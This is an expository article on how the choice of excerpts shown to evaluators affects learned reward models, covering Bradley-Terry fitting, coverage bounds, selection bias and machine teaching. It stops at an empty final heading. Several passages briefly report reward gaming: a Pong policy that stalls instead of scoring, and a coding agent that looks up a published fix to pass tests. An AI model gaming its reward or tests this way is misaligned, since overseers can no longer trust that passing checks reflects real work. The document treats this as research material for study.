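# How the choice of excerpts shown to evaluators shapes learned reward models

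## How judgments of short excerpts become a reward model

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a numerical score to an artificial agent's behaviour. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For a board game, a programmer can write the reward by hand, such as one point for a win. This is harder for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It is unclear what formula would capture the goal, although most people can recognise a clean table. For such tasks, developers collect judgments of recorded behaviour and fit a reward model to them.

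A hypothetical robot carries parcels along city pavements. Its *policy* is the rule, in practice a trained network, that picks an action (speed up, turn, stop) in each situation. Each delivery produces a *trajectory*, the full record of situations and actions in order. If a delivery lasts forty minutes, one person would need about four months of working days to watch a thousand of them, and training may need far more than a thousand. The person therefore sees *excerpts* (also called segments or clips), such as two seconds at a kerb or a doorway. The *evaluator* is the person or model that judges the excerpts, and the *selection rule* is the procedure that decides which excerpts the evaluator gets. The reward model then scores every second of every delivery, including the seconds nobody watched.

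### The preference-learning loop

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind cut the trajectories into clips of 1 to 2 seconds and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Their loop works as follows, with the parcel robot in place of their simulated machines and video games.

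1. The policy makes deliveries and produces trajectories.
2. A selection rule picks pairs of excerpts from those trajectories.
3. An evaluator watches both excerpts and picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell".
4. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores agree as well as possible with the answers so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score it gets from the reward model, and the changed policy goes back out on deliveries.

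These processes run at the same time, so the excerpts the evaluator sees on Friday come from a policy shaped partly by the answers given on Monday.

Contract evaluators typically took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. They gave 700 answers for a simulated robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took between half an hour and five hours. They judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the Atari games, the share was about 0.5%, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, out of 50 million in training. This was enough for the robotics policies to come close to policies trained on the true reward, but the Atari results were more mixed. The method's best-known product is a simulated one-legged robot that does backflips, a task that had no ready-made reward. DeepMind (2017) reports that this took around 900 pieces of feedback. According to OpenAI's *learning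 from human preferences*, the feedback took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an evaluator prefers excerpt $\sigma^1$ to excerpt $\sigma^2$:

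$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ of an excerpt, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and the superscripts 1 and 2 identify the excerpt. The term $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the reward model's score for step $t$, and the hat marks an estimate. The sums run over all the steps of an excerpt, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. An excerpt has a 50% chance of being preferred if the totals are equal, 73% if its total is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings use the gap between two players' ratings in the same way to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

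The fitting procedure looks for the reward model with the smallest loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in D} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

Each entry in the database $D$ holds two excerpts and two weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, that record the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator chose the first excerpt, $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0. If the evaluator called a tie, both are one half. Pairs marked "can't tell" are left out of $D$, so the reward model is not trained on the moments that confuse evaluators most.

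Suppose the reward model gives a total of 1.2 to an excerpt in which the robot slows down for a child, and −0.8 to one in which it cuts across a cyclist. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers the first is 88%. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the evaluator does prefer the first, but 2.13 if they prefer the second, in which case training will adjust the scores to reduce that loss. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula slightly by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

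The evaluator judges each excerpt as a whole, so fitting the reward model means inferring from many comparisons which steps led to the preference. The loss has no term for how a pair was selected for $D$. A situation therefore contributes to the loss once for each pair in which it appears, and not at all if the selection rule leaves it out.

### Where selection enters

Four selection choices shape $D$: which runs supply excerpts, which part of a run becomes an excerpt, which two excerpts form a pair, and which parts of the record the evaluator can see. The same software may make all four choices, but each can go wrong independently.

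Runs differ with the weather, the district and, probably most of all, how long the policy has been trained. A robot in its first week bumps into kerbs and seldom reaches a busy crossing, so labels from that week contain plenty of information about kerbs but very little about how to behave at a crossing. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start, and the rate of questions fell as training went on. For the Atari games, they fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 answers so that newer behaviour carried enough weight.

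Where an excerpt begins and how long it lasts can also change how people judge it. A two-second clip that ends as the robot rolls off the kerb looks fine, even if a van brakes hard in the next two seconds. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. They chose roughly the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the clip. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. The choice may have hurt performance in the game Q*bert, where a policy trained on human answers never beat the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of that game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

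Evaluators judge an excerpt only against the one it is paired with, so the pairing affects the label. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, ran three separately fitted reward models on each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This selection rule, built into reward learning, is called *query selection*, and in some tasks it made the results worse. The two clips in each of their pairs generally began in different situations. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) instead used 350 matched pairs from a simulated off-road vehicle, with the same start, goal and obstacles in both clips of a pair. For the parcel robot, a matched pair would compare two ways of driving down the same street. An unmatched pair might compare an empty pavement with a school gate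 at three o'clock, and the label would then partly reflect the difference in location. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reward should cover, since a robot can choose the empty street and its owner may want it to.

The excerpt also limits what the evaluator can judge. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because video does not show torque, so a reward that included it would represent human preferences badly. Street-camera footage of the parcel robot would show its path but not the jolts to the parcel. If the reward model receives motion-sensor readings as input, its scores can still depend on those jolts, even though the evaluator could not judge them.

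### Three inferences from an excerpt

People use excerpts to judge three things: what label an excerpt deserves, how good the whole policy is, and what reward to assign to situations nobody labelled. A rule for selecting excerpts that helps with one of these judgments may make another less accurate.

Christiano and colleagues told the contractors who labelled clips to judge only the events they saw and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. If a game character had died before the clip began, they could treat the clip as average play. But a sound label may depend on something the clip doesn't show. If a clip shows a robot standing still at a kerb but not the traffic light, the evaluator can't tell whether the robot is being careful or is stuck. People also may not add up reward step by step, as the formula assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*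 (2025) cites 2022 work by Bradley Knox and colleagues, who found that people's labels are better predicted by regret, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best available.

A manager who watches twenty excerpts and decides that the robot is fit for the streets is inferring the quality of the whole policy from those excerpts. The training loop never needs this inference, because $D$ contains no judgments of the whole policy. To make it safely, the manager would have to know how the excerpts relate to the policy's *visitation distribution*, which is how often the robot reaches each kind of situation when it runs. Query selection by disagreement deliberately favors unusual excerpts. Even if all twenty are labeled correctly, eight could show a near miss when the rate on the street is one in a thousand, or none could show one because the selection rule may have left out the crossings.

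A reward model uses labelled excerpts to predict reward in situations nobody labelled, which make up more than 99% of what it scores. These predictions can be wrong even when every label is right. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the start of training, and in the game of Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced very long rallies. A program had generated the labels from the game's true reward, so human error was not the cause. The situations the policy met had changed during training, and the early labels had captured only part of the reward. Even careful coverage of situations does not fully determine the reward. Nayak and colleagues note that comparisons constrain only the ordering of clips and leave the reward for each step open. They therefore penalise scores that are large or that jump from one step to the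 next, to choose among reward models that fit the same answers.

### Longer runs and automated evaluators

The loop looks much the same in 2025 and 2026, and *PB$^2$* (2025) describes it in nearly the same terms, but the runs and the evaluators have changed more. Much recent work concerns language models that repair software or operate a computer through its screen, and computer-use runs have grown from tens of steps to hundreds, as Wan, Zhang and colleagues note in *SeekJudge* (2026). *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) lists two mainstream sources of reward for screen-using agents: a check of the computer's final state, and a model that judges the run. Such a judge often works from an excerpt too, because parts of the run's record are left out. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) by default gave their judges the text of every step but only the last five screens, for runs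 of up to a hundred steps, while their human annotators read everything. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) select at most ten screens, taking the first, the last and those around actions such as text entry, and use the judge's verdict as the training reward. The Bradley-Terry model is also still used. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a policy compare pairs of its own software runs and fit scores to its choices. They first strip out the reasoning and cut long outputs to fit the judge's input.

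An automated judge can look at every run, so the choice of runs matters much less, and the choice of which stretch of a run to judge and which parts to make visible matters more. Labels from real use remain scarce, though. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut coding sessions into segments that run from a user's request to the agent's signal that it has finished. Their most precise label measures how much of a segment's code survives in the final merged version, but it exists for only 4% of segments because the researchers could not trace any code changes to the rest. A trained model scores the others. Automated tests can also supply the reward, but they examine only the final state of the code, as the Qwen Team point out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), so an agent that looks up the published fix can earn the same reward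 as one that finds the bug.

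## Mathematics: what labels on a chosen set of excerpts can determine

The loss covers only labelled pairs. It is easiest to see what this leaves undetermined in a linear reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes that linear models are a common baseline because they are tractable. They also apply to language models, where the features can be the output of a pre-trained network without its last layer, so that only the weights have to be learned.

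### Labels depend on feature differences

Suppose the parcel robot's reward has three features: metres travelled, bumps against the kerb and near-collisions. Let $\Phi(\sigma)$ be the list of feature totals in excerpt $\sigma$, and $\theta$ the list of weights. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\theta \cdot x)}, \qquad x = \Phi(\sigma^1) - \Phi(\sigma^2)$$

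so only the difference $x$ matters. Let the true weights be 0.5 per metre, −1 per bump and −6 per near-collision. In one excerpt the robot covers 3 metres cleanly, and in the other it covers 2 metres and hits the kerb once. Then $x = (1, -1, 0)$ and $\theta \cdot x = 1.5$, so an evaluator prefers the first excerpt 82% of the time. The formula multiplies the near-collision weight by zero. That weight could be −6, 0 or +6 and the prediction would be the same. If no pair in the database differs in near-collisions, the same is true of the whole loss, and more labels of the same kind will not help. This is an example of a wider problem that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse: several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. A fitting procedure that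 penalises large weights would settle on zero here, and near-collisions would then cost the robot nothing.

Labels can determine the weight of near-collisions only if some pairs contain a near-collision in one excerpt and not the other. If both excerpts contain one, the effects on the reward cancel in the comparison. Even when the excerpts differ, if the robot swerves in every near-collision and at no other time, the labels determine only the combined weight of swerving and nearly colliding.

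Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this into an error bound. They collect the differences $x_i$ from $n$ labelled pairs into a matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. If the true reward is linear, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

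where $\theta^*$ is the true list of weights, $d$ the number of features and $C$ a constant. The left side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted score difference, taken over the labelled pairs. Four times as many labels halve the bound. But if no pair differs in near-collisions, an error in that weight adds nothing to the left side, and the bound allows it to be any size.

Random selection often leaves such gaps. If 1 excerpt in 200 contains a near-collision, the chance that 200 random excerpts contain none is $(199/200)^{200}$, or about 37%. There is another 37% chance that they contain exactly one. The weight then depends on a single answer, so one mistake by the evaluator can give it the wrong sign. It takes about 600 random excerpts to reduce the chance of seeing none to 5%. Selecting for near-collisions would require far fewer excerpts.

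### When selection does no harm

With unlimited labels, and leaving out constants, the loss is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} q(\text{pair})\,\big[\,H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)\,\big]$$

where $q$ is how often the selection rule picks a pair, $p^*$ is the true probability that an evaluator prefers the first excerpt, and $p_\theta$ is the reward model's prediction. The term $H$ comes from the evaluators' own inconsistency, and no reward model can reduce it. The term KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the true and predicted probabilities and is zero when they match. Zhu and colleagues use this formula to show that the true reward minimises the loss whichever pairs the rule picks. A reward model that is right about every pair makes every KL term zero, and it doesn't matter how heavily $q$ weights each zero.

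The argument requires three conditions. The selection rule may use only information that the reward model also receives, or selection changes $p^*$. Some reward model in the class must match the true preferences, and $q$ must be above zero for the comparisons that matter. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, fitting it recovers the preferences, but only for pairs compared in the data.

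Selecting clips by something evaluators notice but the reward model can't observe can change what the model learns. Suppose evaluators watch clips with sound, while the reward model receives only positions and speeds. Pedestrians shout in 5% of close passes, where the robot comes within half a metre of them. Compared with a standard clip, a close pass loses 90% of the time if there is a shout and 20% of the time if there isn't. In a random sample, close passes therefore lose about 24% of their comparisons. If the operator instead finds clips by listening for noise, and half the selected close passes contain a shout, they lose 55%. The reward model learns this 55% rate for all close passes because it can't distinguish the two kinds. If it also received sound, it could learn the separate rates of 90% and 20% from either sample.

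Statisticians call the harmless case "missing at random", a condition that Donald Rubin set out in 1976. Selection may then change the mix of inputs but not the distribution of responses to a given input, as *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) explains. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use a related condition from causal inference, unconfoundedness, and point out how chatbot data can violate it. Users often judge the responses to their own prompts. A medical expert is more likely to ask about a niche topic and to prefer a reply full of jargon. A reward model that has no information about the user may then overestimate how much people in general like jargon. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for selection to be harmless. For example, selecting excerpts by the colour of the robot's paint does no harm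 if evaluators don't care about paint.

**A model class without the true preferences.** Three evaluators rank three ways of getting past a crowded bus stop: squeezing through, waiting and taking a detour. The first ranks them detour, squeeze, wait; the second wait, detour, squeeze; and the third squeeze, wait, detour. Two out of three therefore prefer squeezing to waiting, two out of three prefer waiting to a detour, and two out of three prefer a detour to squeezing. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure and proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model matches each option's true average win rate against the options as sampled. If all three options appear equally often, their scores are equal. If the sampling rule draws waiting half the time and the others a quarter each,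 squeezing wins 54% on average, waiting 50% and the detour 46%, so squeezing gets the top score. If the rule favours detours instead, waiting gets the top score, even though the evaluators and their answers are the same.

Munos and colleagues also prove, more generally, that whenever Bradley-Terry scores can't capture the preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on the sampling distribution. More labels don't fix this. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, 131,072 comparisons brought the average error in predicted preference probabilities down to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was right, but only to 6.6 when it was wrong. Munos and colleagues propose training a model that takes both options as input and predicts the preference directly. Such a model can represent circular preferences, but it still has to extrapolate to comparisons nobody labelled.

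If two features nearly always occur together, the labels contain little information about which one people care about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed labels from a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A routine test on held-out data would therefore have missed most of the loss in accuracy. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so correlations within the tested range do occur in practice.

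Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage by connectivity. For any two candidate reward models, they divide how much the models disagree on the labelled pairs by how much they disagree on the situations of interest. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. It is zero in the near-collision example, because two models can differ only in that weight and agree on every label. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The two safety-focused datasets had the lowest connectivity, and models trained on them reached 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity, and the model trained on it reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data was the most accurate, at 82%, although that data had lower connectivity than SHP. The researchers attribute this to larger gaps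 between the scores of UltraFeedback's responses. Four datasets are too few to establish how well connectivity predicts accuracy, but connectivity can be computed before anyone trains a policy.

### Average quality and selection probabilities

A sample that is good for fitting a reward can still misrepresent how often the policy fails. Suppose 10,000 excerpts include 100 risky ones, of which 30% show a failure, and 9,900 routine ones, of which 0.1% do. About 40 excerpts then show a failure, a rate of 0.4%. If evaluators see all 100 risky excerpts and 100 random routine ones, about 15% of their sample will show a failure. Taking 15% as the policy's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of almost 40.

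Weighting each excerpt by one over its probability of selection fixes this. Risky excerpts were certain to be selected, so each counts once, while each routine excerpt had a 1 in 99 chance, so it counts 99 times. The expected weighted number of failures is then $30 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 99 = 39.9$ out of 10,000, which is correct.

However, the estimate is correct only on average. About nine times in ten, the 100 routine excerpts contain no failure and the estimate is 0.3%. Otherwise they usually contain one, which counts as 99 failures and raises the estimate to 1.3%. Weighting can therefore be unstable in small samples, a drawback that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) also describes. A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power below one, which makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias.

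Weighting also works for the clips with shouts. If the operator recorded how likely each clip was to be picked, the weights bring the 55% back to 24%, even though the reward model still can't hear anything. What weighting can't repair is a selection probability of zero. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring excerpts gives all the others no chance. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest mixing in some random picks, or turning the scores into probabilities. They also deal with a complication: a rule that picks excerpts one at a time, without repeats, changes its probabilities as it goes, and simple inverse weights are then wrong. Their corrected weight for the $m$-th of $M$ picks from a pool of $N$ is

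$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability the rule gave that item at that moment. If every remaining item was equally likely, the weight is 1.

These weights are more useful for judging a policy than for training a network. Farquhar and colleagues found that they improved linear regression, which can't fit every point and so depends on having the right mix of points. When they trained neural networks to classify images, the weights removed the bias in the loss, but the networks were about as good as those trained without weights or slightly worse. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel when the weights aren't used, because overfitting makes the loss look too low and picking hard cases makes it look too high. They did not test reward models. They see little downside to using the weights to estimate the quality of a policy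 that has already been trained.

### Low training error and a bad policy

A reward model can be accurate on almost everything evaluators saw and still train a bad policy, because training favours whatever behaviour the model scores highest. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-action example. Suppose the parcel robot arrives at a busy cycle lane, where it can cut across or wait, and can ring its bell or stay silent. Cutting across is worth −1 and ringing the bell 0.1. Of the evaluators' 1,000 comparisons, 999 are between cutting across with the bell and cutting across silently, and only one is between cutting across silently and waiting silently.

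| Action | True reward | Fitted reward if the single answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut across, ring bell | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| Cut across silently | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| Wait silently | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, ring bell | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator favours the worse option about 27% of the time in the one comparison that involves waiting. When that happens, the fitted weight for cutting across becomes positive and grows until it reaches the limit that Zhu and colleagues set on the size of the weights. The trained policy then cuts across and gets −0.9, when it could have had 0.1. The mistake adds only about 0.002 to the average error in predicted score differences over the 1,000 pairs, so it would be hard to detect with a test set drawn in the same way. The database has many excerpts of the robot cutting across, but they are nearly always paired with each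 other. Zhu and colleagues prove that if only one comparison involves waiting, the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons there are.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls the general pattern "reward misidentification", where the learned reward has a low test error but the policy that optimises it does badly under the true reward.

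A low enough error on the labelled excerpts does guarantee a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the rarest behaviour that training might make common. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on those excerpts, with scores measured from a common zero. Suppose that neither the best policy nor the trained one produces any behaviour more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the excerpts. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls this kind of limit global coverage when it holds for every possible policy. The reward model's error on each of the two policies is then at most $C\varepsilon$. Since the trained policy scores at least as high as the best one under the reward model, the true loss is at most $2C\varepsilon$. If a behaviour appears in one labelled excerpt in a thousand and the trained policy produces it every time, $C$ is at least 1,000, and guaranteeing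 a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005.

The bound is a worst case, and a reward model with a larger error may still train a good policy. The four-action case is an extreme construction, because a selection rule that included waiting in even 1% of comparisons would correct the weight as labels accumulated. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a more cautious method succeeds in the same case. It scores each policy by the least favourable weights still consistent with the labels, so behaviour the comparisons cover poorly gets a low score. The method can't be applied directly to neural networks, but Zhu and colleagues see the common practice of penalising a policy for moving far from its starting point as a rough substitute.

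Developers can't calculate $C$ in advance, because it depends on what the policy will learn to do. *The Importance of Online Data* reports that methods which train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons need global coverage, while methods that generate new behaviour during training need only coverage of policies close to the starting one. Collecting new labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps the policy being trained at the time, but not necessarily the next one. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied failures that appear when someone reuses a finished reward model to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy may encounter situations that the old one never reached, or had stopped reaching before most of the labels were collected.

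## Mathematics: the smallest set of examples that teaches a reward

Someone who already knew the right reward could pick the most informative excerpts instead of relying on a random sample to include them. *Machine teaching* is the study of such choices. A teacher who knows the target selects the training examples, and a learner fits a model to them. The smallest set of examples that teaches the target is a benchmark for any selection rule. The same mathematics describes how far a selector could mislead a learner.

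### The teaching dimension

Suppose 1,000 clips show the parcel robot overtaking a pedestrian, sorted by how much room it leaves, and a clip is acceptable if the gap exceeds some threshold. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to label only two clips, the widest unacceptable pass and the narrowest acceptable one, because all the other labels follow from those two. A learner that chooses which clips to ask about can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each answer, so it needs about 10 labels, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If the labelled clips arrive in random order, the learner can be certain only once it has seen both boundary clips, which takes 667 labels on average.

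*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the continuous version, where the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 1. To locate it within a thousandth, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 questions it chooses itself, or two examples chosen by a teacher. To locate it within a millionth, the learner needs about a million random examples or 20 questions, but still only two examples from a teacher.

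Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a class $C$ of possible targets as

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

where $\mathcal{T}(c)$ contains every set of correctly labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other target in the class, and $|T|$ is the number of examples in a set. It is the number of well-chosen examples that suffices for the hardest target. For thresholds it is 2. The examples must work for any learner that agrees with the labels. Otherwise teacher and learner could cheat with a code, such as showing clip 417 to mean "the threshold is at 417".

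Some very simple classes are hard to teach. Suppose that either all 1,000 clips are acceptable or exactly one isn't. One label is enough to teach that clip 417 is the exception, but teaching that there is no exception takes all 1,000 labels, because each acceptable clip rules out only one possibility. Goldman and Kearns use such a class to show how large the teaching dimension can get. Similarly, a developer who wants to show that a policy has no rare fault can't reduce the number of labels needed by choosing clips cleverly.

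The teaching dimension is also a lower limit on the number of questions needed by a learner that chooses its own. If the learner could identify every target with fewer questions, a teacher could use those questions and their answers as a smaller set of examples.

### Comparisons as cuts

Suppose a reward is linear in its features, with weights $\theta$. If an evaluator who makes no errors prefers excerpt $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$, the weights must satisfy $\theta \cdot x \ge 0$, where $x$ is the feature totals of $\sigma^1$ minus those of $\sigma^2$. This inequality restricts the weights to one side of a plane through zero. After several comparisons, the remaining region contains the weights that satisfy every inequality. A teaching set for a reward is the smallest set of comparisons that leaves the same region as all possible comparisons would.

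*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) works through an example on a grid with two rows of three squares. Let the top-left square be the parcel robot's depot, the top-middle square a crowded market, and the rest pavement. The reward has a weight $\theta_p$ for each pavement square, including the depot, and $\theta_m$ for the market. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

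From the top-right square, the robot can go straight through the market or take a detour along the bottom row. The detour has feature totals of 4.10 for pavement and 0 for the market, against 1.81 and 0.90 for the direct route. An evaluator who prefers the detour therefore implies

$$2.29\,\theta_p - 0.90\,\theta_m \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \theta_m \le 2.54\,\theta_p.$$

A second comparison, between going straight to the depot and lingering on the pavement, gives $\theta_p \le 0$. Together, the two comparisons mean that pavement carries a penalty and that the market's penalty is at least 2.54 times as large. Apart from ties, those are exactly the rewards for which avoiding the market is the best policy on this grid.

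With two features, two comparisons are enough for any region that has some width, because the region is a wedge with at most two sides. With three features, the region can be a cone with any number of sides, and each side needs its own comparison.

The teaching set determines the policy on this grid but not the reward. If pavement is worth −1, the market could be worth −4 or −100. On another street, where avoiding the market takes ten extra squares, a robot would go through the market if it were worth −4 but not if it were worth −100, if we ignore the discount. A reward model taught with a minimal set of comparisons could therefore fail when a developer reuses it elsewhere.

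These counts also assume that evaluators never make mistakes. The comparisons that locate a boundary most precisely are close calls, which evaluators often get wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two excerpts' totals differ by 0.1, evaluators choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. It then takes about 1,100 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. Noise also helps, because the rate of disagreement reveals the size of a difference. With two features, two suitable pairs determine both weights if evaluators answer them often enough, and the pairs don't have to be close calls.

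### Algorithms for choosing demonstrations

Most of this work uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner watches good behaviour and infers the reward behind it. The learner assumes that each demonstrated action is at least as good as every alternative, so one demonstration can supply many cuts. In the six-square grid, a single trip from the top-right square supplies both cuts that matter.

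*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents an algorithm that repeatedly adds the demonstration that most reduces the volume of possible reward weights. It estimates this volume by drawing random weights and counting how many satisfy all the constraints from the demonstrations so far. In tests on four navigation tasks with three features, the algorithm tended to start demonstrations where two routes were almost equally good, since the choice there reveals how the features trade off. Learners given random demonstrations needed about 16 times as many to perform similarly in two of the tasks, and 8 times as many in the other two.

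People rarely found these demonstrations on their own. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach one of the tasks. Of the 40 who were told only to choose informative paths, 5 picked an optimal set. The other 40 were also advised to start where the alternatives were good options too, and 17 of them picked an optimal set. The advice reduced the learner's average remaining uncertainty in every task, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

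Brown and Niekum found that the volume method can stop too early. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the cuts face each other and leave a flat region with no volume. The algorithm then stops, although it may have learned nothing about other features. Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), instead treats teaching as a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Goldman and Kearns had already shown that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to this problem. Exact solutions are hard to compute, but a greedy method gets within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

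1. Compute the best policy for the known reward, and the cuts that define the region of rewards for which it is best.
2. Remove every cut that the others already imply.
3. Generate demonstrations from each starting state and list the cuts each one supplies.
4. Keep adding the demonstration that supplies the most missing cuts until none are missing.

They compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. Each example was one state and the action taken there.

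| Method | Examples | States where the learned policy chose wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT without step 2 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random examples | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

With about the same number of examples, SCOT made one fifteenth as many errors as random selection. Removing redundant cuts reduced the number of examples by almost three quarters. But SCOT needs the true reward as input, so it can't replace query selection, where developers are still trying to learn the reward. Brown and Niekum use it as a benchmark for methods that select their own queries, and one recent method came close to it.

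### Value alignment verification

A set of comparisons that teaches a reward can also test for one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) proposes a "driver's test" in which a robot chooses which trajectory it prefers from each pair the tester presents. If its answers satisfy all the cuts that define the tester's region, every policy that is best under the robot's reward is also best under the tester's. The same test works for any robot that shares the tester's features, and the tester doesn't have to work out the robot's full reward.

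In one example, a robot crosses an island to a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water. Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulator in which the tester's values were known only through preferences. A simulated evaluator answered 100 questions, and removing the redundant ones left a six-question test that classified every reward in the test set correctly. In a pilot with labels from real people, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

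The test is short because it relies on strong assumptions. The robot must act on a reward that is linear in the shared features and answer according to that same reward. If the tester can only watch actions, no finite number of observations can prove that a policy is always right, because a policy may choose actions at random. A robot that runs a particular red light 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there.

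For such cases, Brown and colleagues compared several ways of choosing where to check the robot's actions. One method checked *critical states*, in which the choice of action matters much more than usual. Many of these states were important for the same reason, so this method used more questions than the others. SCOT avoids such repetition and was the most accurate of the methods that only check actions. A rule that ranks excerpts one at a time by importance can likewise waste many of its selections on excerpts that are important for the same reason.

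Two test environments are also provably enough to check a robot across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward. In each test, the robot chooses between staying where it is and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds make the gamble slightly worse than staying in one environment and slightly better in the other. However, the tester has to see the robot's choice in every state, so even two environments can require a very large number of observations.

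### When the teacher misjudges the learner

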